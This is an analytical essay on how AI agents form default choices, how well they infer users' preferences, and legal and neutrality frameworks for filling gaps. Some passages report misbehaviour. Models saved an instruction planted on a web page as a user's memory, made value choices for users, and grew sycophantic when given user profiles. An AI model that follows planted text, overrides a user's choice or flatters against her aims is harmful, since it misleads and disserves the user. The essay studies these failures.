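A default that AI agents share can look like a firm preference even when it isn't one. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a small web application and asked them to add a feature. The task left one decision open, such as whether to return a task's identification number as a number (1) or as text ("1"), and automatic tests accepted either option. The researchers tried six such decisions with two Claude models and two GPT models, running each combination of decision and model 15 times, for a total of 360 runs.

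With no relevant code to copy, all four agents had the same default for each decision and chose it in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers then supplied six existing files that all did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs.

This is more agreement than Jiang and colleagues found for metaphors, even though the agents came from rival companies. But each shared default was also the most direct way to write the code. The application already stored the identification number as a number, so returning it as text would have taken an extra step for no stated reason, and a programmer in a hurry might also have skipped it. The result can therefore be explained without anyone preferring numbers, although programmers' and raters' preference for simple code may have contributed. Agents' preference for familiar libraries is different, because some of those libraries did not suit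 the job.

The reversal shows that the defaults were weak, but the agents may still have had a preference, just as an employee may follow a house style they dislike. The reversal also shows that defaults measured in an empty project are a poor guide to what an agent will do in a user's own project, where evidence of the user's practice is available.

How much evidence an agent needed depended on where the evidence was. Three of the six files dealt with the same part of the application as the new feature, and three dealt with a neighbouring part. The researchers varied how many files in one group used a particular option while the other group used its opposite:

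| Files using the option | Agents adopted it |
|---|---|
| One of the three closest files | 21% |
| Two of the three closest files | 49% |
| All three closest files | 96% |
| All three neighbouring files | 4% |

Moving the same number of examples to different files raised one agent's adoption from 0 of 15 runs to all 15. A written rule worked more reliably than examples. When every existing file did the opposite of what the researchers wanted, a rule that specified which option to use and stated that it took priority succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, while a code example alone succeeded in 38.

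The agents therefore deferred to the user's established practice mainly when it was consistent and close at hand. An AI travel agent that behaved similarly might respect a traveller's record of booking refundable flights but ignore her refundable hotel bookings. This example is speculative, since travel records are messier than code, but it suggests that a default can persist even when an agent has seen evidence against it.

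### Why agreement does not reveal its source

The pooled preferences of raters would make models agree, but so would at least three other things.

Shared text is one possible cause of the sameness. Models learn to predict much the same books and web pages, so they may start with the same favourites. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a Llama model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on about 950 ordinary sample answers and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics tested later, and no rater took part. The model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding a single training example that used the favourite raised its share of the model's answers to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect.

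Fortier and colleagues conclude that sample answers bring out favourites already in the model but do not introduce new ones. The second claim is too strong for developers' data, because the researchers' own model learned the sandwich from five to seven repetitions, under 1% of the training set. Models also don't simply repeat the most common words. In Parikh's census, the models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in ordinary writing in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named.

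Models could also agree because people do, or because the task makes one option easier. A river is a familiar comparison for time, and returning a number as a number is the obvious way to write the code.

Models also acquire traits from one another, as when models trained on GPT-3.5's answers picked up its neutrality. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. Such tracing is rare because most developers do not publish their training data.

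Pooled ratings remain a plausible cause of the sameness. The earlier arithmetic showed how training can turn a 60% majority among raters into a default that appears 98% of the time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites work that attributes the sameness to raters' preference for familiar text, which would push every developer's model in the same direction even if no two developers shared a rater. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of several hundred answers and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one answer higher where people see no clear winner, and training would then eliminate the others.

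These sources also influence one another. For example, people compare time to a river, so the comparison appears in books. Models learn it from the books, raters find it pleasant, and other models train on the resulting text. Once all the models prefer the comparison, it is hard to tell from their agreement where the preference began.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the difficulty exact. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ and some evidence E,

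P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Agreement among models favors one explanation over the other only to the extent that the explanation predicts it better. Suppose models would be 90% likely to agree this much if ratings were the main cause, and 85% likely if shared text were. Someone who started with even odds should then favor ratings by only about 1.06 to 1. More examples of the same kind of agreement would help very little, because they would have the same possible causes.

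### Comparisons that would separate the causes

To find the source of a shared default, researchers have to change one possible source and hold the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to change |
|---|---|
| Text the model first learned to predict | The starting model |
| Convention or simplicity | The task, so that another option becomes the usual or simplest one |
| Copying between models | Who or what wrote the sample answers |
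| Pooled ratings | Who rates the answers |

Two of the studies already described come close to this. Christian and colleagues held the ratings fixed and changed the starting model, and the resulting reward models still favoured different words. Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings a model learned from, and its answers shifted by a few points. The starting model and the choice of raters therefore both matter, at least for the qualities those researchers measured.

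A cheaper method is to test the same model after each stage of training. If a default appears before raters have judged any answers, that model's raters did not create it, though they may have strengthened it. Parikh tested three series of open models this way and found that they moved most towards the shared answers when they were trained on sample answers.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show why such results need careful interpretation. They measured how much of the original variety in meaning each training stage removed in two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, across 15 tasks. The Think version learned to reason from sample answers by only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider mix of sources.

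| Version | Lost with sample answers | Lost with preference data | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct | 38% | 23% | 34% |

Preference data seem to have little effect on variety in Think but a considerable effect in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think having already lost most of its variety. The two are not independent, however, because Instruct also started from Think's first stage. Versions that skipped both stages and trained only on tasks with automatic rewards kept 93% of the variety on average. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm.

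A model that learns from sample answers does not inevitably lose variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied as well as less varied than the data they should match, and that further training on suitable examples can correct both errors.

Even with a perfect stage-by-stage record, researchers could not tell whose preferences a default reflects if the sample answers came from another company's model. They would have to trace the default back through that model, whose training data are usually secret.

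The most direct test for an AI travel agent would be to train two copies of one model on ratings of the same itineraries. People who usually pay for refundable tickets would provide the ratings for one copy, and people who usually buy the cheapest fare would provide them for the other. If the two agents then booked different tickets for the same vague request, the difference would come from the raters' preferences. If they booked the same ticket, the choice would probably come from the training text, the sample answers or the task. The itineraries would need to differ in their refund terms, because raters can't pass on a preference between options they never see, as the work on Community Alignment found.

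A test of premise 4 would also need to include the users' own choices. Researchers could let travellers choose from the full list of flights before seeing what the agent would have booked, and then look at the trips on which travellers and raters disagree. If the agents trained by the two panels each made the same choices as their own raters on those trips, they would be encoding other people's preferences in the sense the argument needs. If their choices matched neither the travellers' nor the raters', they would still be poor delegates, but not because of their raters.

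## How much of a user's own preference an agent can recover

Premise 4 is that raters' and developers' preferences differ from the user's. If an agent could work out the user's preferences from a short request and a little context, it would matter much less whose tastes had shaped its defaults. Several recent studies measure how well agents can do this, and their results depend partly on what counts as the user's preference.

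### What counts as the user's preference

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what her choices indicate she wants. The two can conflict, as when a traveller says she cares only about price but regularly pays $60 extra to avoid a night in an airport. A considered preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. It can differ from both, as it seems to have for the Google users who wanted to keep Bing after trying it for two weeks.

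Sometimes the user has no preference yet. Suppose the cheapest route from Melbourne to Washington requires separate tickets from two airlines. If the first flight is late and the traveller misses the second, the second airline owes her nothing. A traveller who has never heard of this arrangement has no preference about it for a default to get wrong.

This traveller might refuse the separate tickets once someone explained the risk, unlike one who doesn't mind which airport she uses. Premise 4 is therefore false of the tickets if it refers to what she wants now, but it may be true if it refers to her considered preferences.

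### Telling an agent or showing it

Ellis and Huang compared stated and revealed preferences as ways to guide an agent. Their 267 American subjects made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as a certain sum and a gamble on a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 more choices of a similar kind, and the researchers counted how many of those choices Claude Opus 4.5 predicted correctly.

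| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Even with no information about the person, Claude was right 65% of the time, partly because a few pairs had an obviously better option. Seeing all 13 choices added 9 points, about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Probably no agent could reach a perfect score, since people don't always make the same choice twice. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so Claude seems to have used the information about as well as a purpose-built formula.

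Two of the 13 choices were enough to bring the agent's match rate up to the level it reached with written instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs. Two easy choices, which nearly everyone made the same way, raised the rate only to 68%. For an agent that books travel, one past booking in which the traveller gave up something she valued may be more useful than ten in which the best flight was obvious.

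Written instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same 13 choices averaged 1,546. Claude's did almost as well as the choices themselves, so written instructions can convey a preference for risk, even though most people don't write ones that do.

People whose choices departed from textbook theory were harder to predict. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize M to an 80% chance of a larger prize H. In standard theory, the value of a gamble is the probability of the prize multiplied by its utility u, so this choice implies

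u(M) > 0.8 × u(H)

Now divide both probabilities by four. The choice is between a 25% chance of M and a 20% chance of H, and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(M) > 0.2 × u(H)

The same person should choose M again, but many people switch to H. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals like this in each person's choices. Each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4.1 points for an agent given written instructions and by 2.6 points for an agent given past choices. They suggest that people who make these reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

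The subjects also chose which of their two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which chance could explain. Letting users choose between describing themselves and sharing their history may therefore do little to help them find the method that suits them.

An agent that has both kinds of evidence must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang think that differences in training may explain this. The two models could therefore choose different flights for a traveller who writes that layovers don't bother her but has always paid to avoid them. So even a personalised agent needs a default for which evidence of the user's preferences to follow, and the user is unlikely to have set it.

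### Guessing the hidden clause

Users' requests are often messier than lottery choices. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) studied a more realistic kind of gap. They took real contracts, hid one clause in each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers chose among four possible outcomes. In one case, a talent agency had arranged a concert for a musician, who slipped, fell and had to cancel. Readers had to decide whether the agency was still entitled to its commission. Under the hidden clause, it was, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

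Across three such contracts, members of the public were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Half of the lawyers and judges had practiced for at least 18 years. Six language models averaged 88%. Random guessing would give 25%.

To find out how the models did this, Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell to 68%. The models had scored 63 points above chance with the contract and 43 without it, which fits the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. For the musician's contract, an unusual deal, accuracy without the text was barely better than chance.

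The researchers then tested the models on 119 newer contracts, where accuracy averaged 87%. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed usual practice, but only 59.8% of the time when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so the split is approximate. But accuracy fell to a similar level, 60%, when the researchers rewrote the original three contracts to favour the other side.

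These figures suggest that an agent can serve a typical user well with very little information, because its expectations about people in general usually fit her. An unusual user depends on the agent noticing evidence that she is unusual. It often will, since the model tested got many of the unusual clauses right, and it would have got almost none right by reciting usual practice. But the model still made errors about six times as often on those clauses as on ordinary ones.

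An average score can hide this difference. Suppose nine in ten users have the usual preference at some gap, and the agent is right 93.6% of the time for them and 59.8% of the time for everyone else, as with the contracts. It would be right about 90% of the time overall (0.9 × 93.6 + 0.1 × 59.8), and a developer might see no problem, but it would be wrong about 40% of the time for the other tenth. Switching agents might not help those users, because all six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule, and mostly chose the same wrong answers.

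A traveller's request also contains much less evidence than a contract. The clauses of a contract depend on one another, so the price and cancellation terms can indicate who agreed to bear a risk. The request "Buy the cheapest flight to Washington" has no other clauses to consult. Unless the agent can see her past bookings, it is closer to the models that were given only the contract's title.

Arbel and Hoffman also acknowledge that their results are less informative about points the parties never considered. They created the gaps by hiding terms the parties had negotiated, so a right answer always existed. The traveller who hasn't heard of separate tickets has never considered whether to accept them, so the results are less informative about that case.

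### Copies of particular people

If agents serve unusual users poorly because they lack information about them, more information should help. Researchers have tested this with digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one person and used to predict that person's answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. Answering them took each person almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers then ran 19 new studies in which people and their twins faced the same questions, and compared them on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as

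1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

averaged over people. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also measured how well the differences between twins tracked the differences between people, as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
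|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins slightly more accurate than a model given no information about the person, but any advantage over a model given only demographic facts could have been due to chance. The answers did help the twins tell people apart. Peng and colleagues show how both results can be true with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are one point off for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order. Similarly, an agent might learn that Ana minds waiting more than Ben does without learning how much either would pay to avoid an hour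 of it.

The twins' answers were also closer to those the same model gave without any personal information (an average distance of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2%). A long profile therefore moved the model away from its defaults, but not very far. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views.

An earlier project, described in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), had more encouraging results. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The models reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Models given only demographic facts scored about 70%. These figures are relative to people's own consistency, so if participants repeated 80% of their answers,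 for example, a score of 85% would mean the models matched 68%.

Peng and colleagues suggest treating the earlier result with caution because its tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data, and because outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. But the two projects measured success differently, and an interview may reveal things about a person that 500 fixed questions miss.

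Matching a population's overall answers is much easier than matching each member's. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that randomly swapping the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the average unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In their tests, twins reproduced average results from experiments but gave little indication of who differed from the average. Newer models and fuller profiles did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about predictions of personality, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

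Answering a survey is different from booking a flight, and an agent that books travel may have better evidence of a user's preferences than a personality test provides. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two past choices about risk noticeably improved predictions of later choices about risk. In Peng and colleagues' studies, hundreds of answers on mostly different subjects helped little. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that an agent needs evidence from similar decisions. Coding agents also followed a project's own habits mainly when the examples were consistent and nearby. What a traveller paid to avoid earlier layovers is probably more useful to an agent than a long description of her character.

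### Preferences that form during the task

An agent that lacks evidence of a user's preference can ask, and in some cases it clearly should. In a restaurant booking example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the agent may infer the user's usual restaurant from past reservations but has to ask for the time and the number of guests. The test also includes cases where history is a poor guide because the user's habits are changing, the usual option is unavailable, or today's instruction overrides an old pattern.

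An agent can learn a user's preference by asking only if the user has one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline or material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. The features people needed help with varied from person to person, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features to offer help with.

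Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test with simulated users who knew only some of their preferences at first. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received complete preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the user form them over five turns of conversation, the user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% for any type of product. The models could search well enough, but the users often learned too little to say what they wanted or to recognise it on the final list.

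*AcCoRD* (2026), another test of agents working with users, includes preferences that no direct question can bring out, because the user realises she has them only when the agent shows her something relevant. The traveller's objection to the separate tickets is such a preference. Asking "Do you have any other preferences?" would not reveal it, but saying "This fare is $210 cheaper, but if you miss the connection you will have to buy a new ticket" might.

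Human travel agents apparently handle this better. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), travellers felt that AI did not infer their unspoken needs. The study also found that AI systems tend to produce rigid itineraries, while travellers and human agents leave some decisions for later. Postponing a decision makes sense when a preference hasn't formed. An AI agent could hold a fare for a day, if the airline allows it, while the traveller finds out whether she minds the connection.

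An agent that helps a user form a preference also influences it. The traveller may accept the separate tickets if the agent mentions the $210 saving first, but refuse them if it begins with a story about someone stranded in Los Angeles. Either way, the agent can truthfully report that it followed her preference, even though the habits of explanation it learned in training helped produce that preference.

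### When a stored preference spreads

A remembered preference can affect decisions it has nothing to do with, even though memory is supposed to help agents follow their users' preferences. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on everyday questions, changing only what each model remembered about the user. Twenty of the questions depended on the user's values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral memories, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off at most 3% of the time.

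Cahyono then added a memory that the user prefers short, simple answers. In a separate condition, the user asked for a summary of a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and some models saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. The table shows how often each model then made the choice for the user.

| Model | User had stated a preference for short answers | Web page had tried to plant a preference |
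|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

The highest figures are for preferences that the user never had, so they show how an outsider could manipulate an agent's memory. The first column is more relevant to ordinary personalisation. There, a family choosing between a flight and a train to Edinburgh was told to take the train, partly because of its smaller carbon footprint. The model decided how much the family should care about emissions, although the preference the user had expressed was about the length of answers.

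An agent can keep its answers short without deciding for the user. Cahyono also had models list the points the user needed to know before they looked at the user's profile, and then write a simple answer. In a version of the test with stronger pressure to be brief, this reduced how often the models decided for the user, from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku 5.5. An agent can therefore use a stored preference to shape how it presents a choice and still leave the choice to the user.

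Personal information can also make models more likely to go along with claims they should question. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this in 14 models. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the user's message, raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to tempt the models into agreeing, so these figures don't show how often models do this in normal use.

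How an agent stores information seems to matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when they used systems that extract and save memories than when they were given the earlier conversations, and that the extraction step caused much of the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, though not for every model.

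This may not be because raters reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of preference data and found only a weak tendency to prefer the more agreeable answer, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%.

An agent that flatters a user acts on what she believes at the expense of what she wants. For example, a traveller may be sure that 40 minutes is enough to change planes and clear immigration in Los Angeles. If the agent agrees and books the connection, it respects her stated view but may keep her from reaching Washington, which was her aim.

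### Agreeing with one's own agent

Users might catch such failures if they helped to build their agents and could check the results. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom. Each filled in a survey about their values, home and circumstances, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview, participants corrected the description and compared their own views on household energy with those of an agent based on it. If the two differed too much, the description was revised and the agent tried again.

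Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents separately answered questions about new situations, the agreement between their answers ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents resembled one another more than the people did, and they never took a neutral position, though some people did. When a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging while little renewable power was available, the agent always supported the idea and the person opposed it, often because the person might need the car urgently.

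No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent, and mainly on questions where the researcher had adjusted it until it agreed with them. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" because taking part gave people confidence in the agent that its later answers did not justify.

Several participants thought their agent's answer was better than their own, and some changed their minds after reading it. One had supported making a discounted tariff depend on when households used electricity. After reading the agent's concerns about people who can't easily change their routines, the participant decided the agent had captured everything they would want. Another, who had objected to automatic control of appliances, realised from the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by outsiders.

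The second case looks like a person discovering a considered preference with some help. The first could be that too, or the person may have adopted the model's default because it sounded more generous. Fell points out that people rarely have settled views on such questions, so there may be no fixed preference to judge the agent against. The study was small and used one model, but it exposes a problem with measuring an agent by its users' approval, because a user who has adopted the agent's view counts as a success for personalisation.

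Even a perfect record of good recommendations doesn't show that an agent ranks options as its user does. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that ranks options consistently but may misread the list it is choosing from, for instance by overlooking an option. An observer can sometimes work out part of the agent's ranking. If it picks B from a short list and A from a longer list that includes everything on the short one, it must rank A above B, because the model assumes that an agent that notices B on the short list will also notice it on the longer one. Without such evidence, the order of A and B remains unknown. The agent's ranking could therefore differ from the user's even if all its recommendations have suited her, and the difference would appear only when it chose something unsuitable from a new list.

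### Where premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is often false for a typical user at a familiar gap, since models were right about 94% of the time when a hidden clause followed usual practice. It is also false where the user has no preference.

Premise 4 is most plausible when the user is unusual and the agent has little relevant evidence about her. Better models will probably predict her preferences more accurately only where such evidence exists. Even a very capable agent can't deduce from a one-line request that a traveller would happily spend a day in Doha because her sister lives there. If she mentions her sister, or has booked the same stopover twice before, a good agent has a fair chance of inferring that she would want the stopover.

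These errors don't always reflect the tastes of raters or developers. As with the blockbuster film, a guess based on what most people want can be wrong for the traveller with a sister in Doha, whoever the raters were. The studies of contracts and lotteries compare models' guesses with people's choices, but they don't show whose preferences caused the wrong guesses. They are stronger evidence for the part of premise 4 that says an agent's default can differ from the user's preference than for the part that attributes the difference to raters and developers.

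If the user has no preference yet, whether premise 4 is true may depend on what the agent tells her. If the agent explains that the cheapest fare involves separate tickets and she rejects them, buying the cheapest fare by default conflicts with her preference, but if it buys them without telling her and both flights are on time, she may never form a preference.

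## Personalised, neutral or conventional: what an agent owes its user

A traveller whose agent bought her separate tickets without telling her has lost nothing if both flights are on time, but she may still object that the decision was hers to make. Whether she is right is a moral question, which evidence about where defaults come from can't settle. It makes little sense to blame or punish an agent, so the duties strictly belong to its developers and operators. What an agent owes its user therefore means how those companies ought to make it behave.

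### How the law fills gaps

Courts face a similar problem when the parties to a contract disagree about something it doesn't mention. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner published a theory of the rules courts use to fill such gaps. Three kinds of default from the resulting debate apply to agents.

A conventional default gives the parties what most people in their position would have agreed to. For example, when a contract for goods leaves out the price, American commercial law sets it at a reasonable price at the time of delivery. A tailored default gives these particular parties what they would have agreed to, so the court has to learn something about them. An information-forcing default gives one party something it doesn't want, so that people in its position will speak up beforehand. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) gives *Hadley v Baxendale*,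 an English case of 1854, as the standard example. A carrier was late with a broken mill shaft, and the court refused to make it pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier hadn't known that the mill would stand idle. That rule gives customers who could lose a lot a reason to tell the carrier beforehand.

Some scholars doubt that courts use information-forcing defaults. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains none of the harsher kind. Boardman thinks it contains at least one, the rule that courts read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. But she thinks the rule works badly, because policyholders are hard to inform and insurers can ignore a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and is passed on to customers.

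An agent that stops to ask is using an information-forcing default on its user, who knows best what she wants. A law that made developers pay for bad choices their agents made without asking would instead pressure developers to explain their defaults. Boardman's doubts would apply to such a law too, because developers that all faced the same cost might raise their prices rather than explain.

Agency law combines tailored and conventional defaults. A delegate who knows what the principal (the person they act for) meant by an instruction should follow that meaning. Otherwise, the delegate should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. An AI agent with the same duty would use a tailored default where it knows enough about the user and a conventional one where it doesn't. This leaves open how hard the agent should try to learn more about the user.

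Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law*, object to basing defaults on what most people would choose, except for well-advised businesses that only want to make money. They think that when ordinary people take jobs, marry or buy homes, the default should help them direct their own lives, even if that is somewhat less efficient. They also think defaults that protect someone should usually be harder to change, a quality Ungerer (2026), in *Default Rules*, calls stickiness. By this reasoning, a hint should be enough to change an agent's default about aisle seats, but a remark that the traveller is in a hurry shouldn't switch off its check before a nonrefundable purchase.

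### Four meanings of "neutral"

A developer that makes its agent neutral to avoid choosing among these defaults would still have to choose a kind of neutrality. A neutral agent could use only the criteria its user stated, treat rival viewpoints or products equally, make choices that match the population's across all users, or leave the choice to the user.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to donate $200 to a charity that helps children, order a week's groceries, and write to her husband about their divorce, proposing that the children live with her during the week.

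| Meaning of "neutral" | Donation | Groceries | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only stated criteria | Thousands of charities qualify, so the agent draws lots | Any milk will do, even one she dislikes | She gave the proposal but no tone |
| Treat rivals equally | 200 charities get $1 each | Every brand of eggs has the same chance | Her husband's case gets half of her letter |
| Mirror the population | A lottery weighted by what other people give to | A lottery weighted by what other people buy | The tone varies as other people's letters do |
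| Leave the choice open | She picks from a shortlist | She answers forty questions | She picks one of two drafts |

Using only stated criteria fails in all three cases because the instructions contain too few. Equal treatment makes sense when someone wants information about a dispute, but this letter is the woman's own, and she didn't ask her agent to argue for both sides.

When an agent serves millions of people, mirroring the population has the advantage that no charity or brand would gain or lose support because of the agent's habits. For any one user, though, the choice becomes a lottery, and the earlier flight example showed that a lottery suits fewer people than always choosing the most popular option.

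Leaving the choice open works well for the letter, since drafts take little effort and she would want to read it before sending it anyway. It works fairly well for the donation, although someone has to decide which charities to shortlist. With the groceries, she would have to do the work she was trying to delegate.

### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral about politics. The centre of the political spectrum is itself a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can check whether a system is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The people and texts that shape a model have political leanings, and a model that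 was neutral on average could still lean one way in a particular answer.

According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought governments could not achieve neutral effects because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life. A shopping agent has the same difficulty. Listing products by price helps cheap producers, and listing them alphabetically helps companies whose names begin with A.

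Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it. A model can refuse a question, sidestep it, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased. A system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leanings, or disclose its overall bias. Finally, people can choose among systems that lean in different directions.

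Two of these approximations conflict, because treating all users alike rules out the personalisation needed to reflect each user's leanings. Two people who both demand a neutral agent may therefore want incompatible things. Every approximation also has a drawback. Refusal favours no side but leaves the user without an answer, and presenting every view can make weak positions look respectable. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, about rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it offered several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, although the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate.

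One reply, which Fisher and colleagues mention themselves, is that a rule's justification may be neutral even if its effects can't be. A justification is neutral if it doesn't assume that one way of life is better than another. "Ask before spending more than $500" seems to qualify, since a monk and a gambler could both accept the reason for it. That reason still assumes respect for people's own decisions, but this is a much smaller commitment than a view about how they should spend their money.

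A second reply replaces the ideal with something measurable. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer by how many people on each side of an issue approve of it. They first discard any answer that could gain approval on one side without losing any on the other. From those that remain, they choose the one with the smallest value of

|s₁ − s₂|

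where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. In this invented example, answer B is the neutral one:

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 58% |
| C | 40% | 40% |
| D | 35% | 75% |

The two sides approve of Answer C more equally, but both prefer Answer B. Disappointing everyone equally, as a refusal might, therefore doesn't make an answer better under this definition.

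Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers to questions on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. When answers gave each side one short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of these answers was also less than 10% lower than their approval of answers written from their own side's point of view. The usual answers of the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's didn't show this overall lean.

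This shows that a useful kind of neutrality is achievable for models that answer questions. It doesn't refute Fisher and colleagues, because someone still has to decide what the sides are, and people can approve of an answer that is wrong. Neutrality of this kind also helps much less with actions. An answer about abortion can include a paragraph from each side, but a woman who asks her agent to support a good cause is unlikely to want it to send $100 to each of two opposing campaigns.

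### When a question is worth its cost

If an agent can't be neutral and doesn't know what its user wants, it can ask. Suppose that a wrong guess costs the user $40 and that answering a question costs her $3 worth of attention. Let p be the share of similar users who would want something other than the default. Guessing then costs an average of $40 × p, so the agent should ask when

40 × p > 3

or when p is above 7.5%. If 30% of users differ from the default, guessing costs $12 on average and the agent should ask. If only 5% differ, guessing costs $2 and the question isn't worth it.

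An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. Suppose reading the statement costs the user $0.50, and she catches half the wrong guesses in time to change them at no further cost.

| Users who differ from the default | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **$0.80** | $0.90 | $3.00 |
| 5% | $2.00 | **$1.50** | $3.00 |
| 30% | $12.00 | $6.50 | **$3.00** |

The policy with the lowest figure in each row is in bold. On these figures, the agent should stay silent when fewer than 2.5% of users differ, ask when more than 12.5% do, and state its assumption in between.

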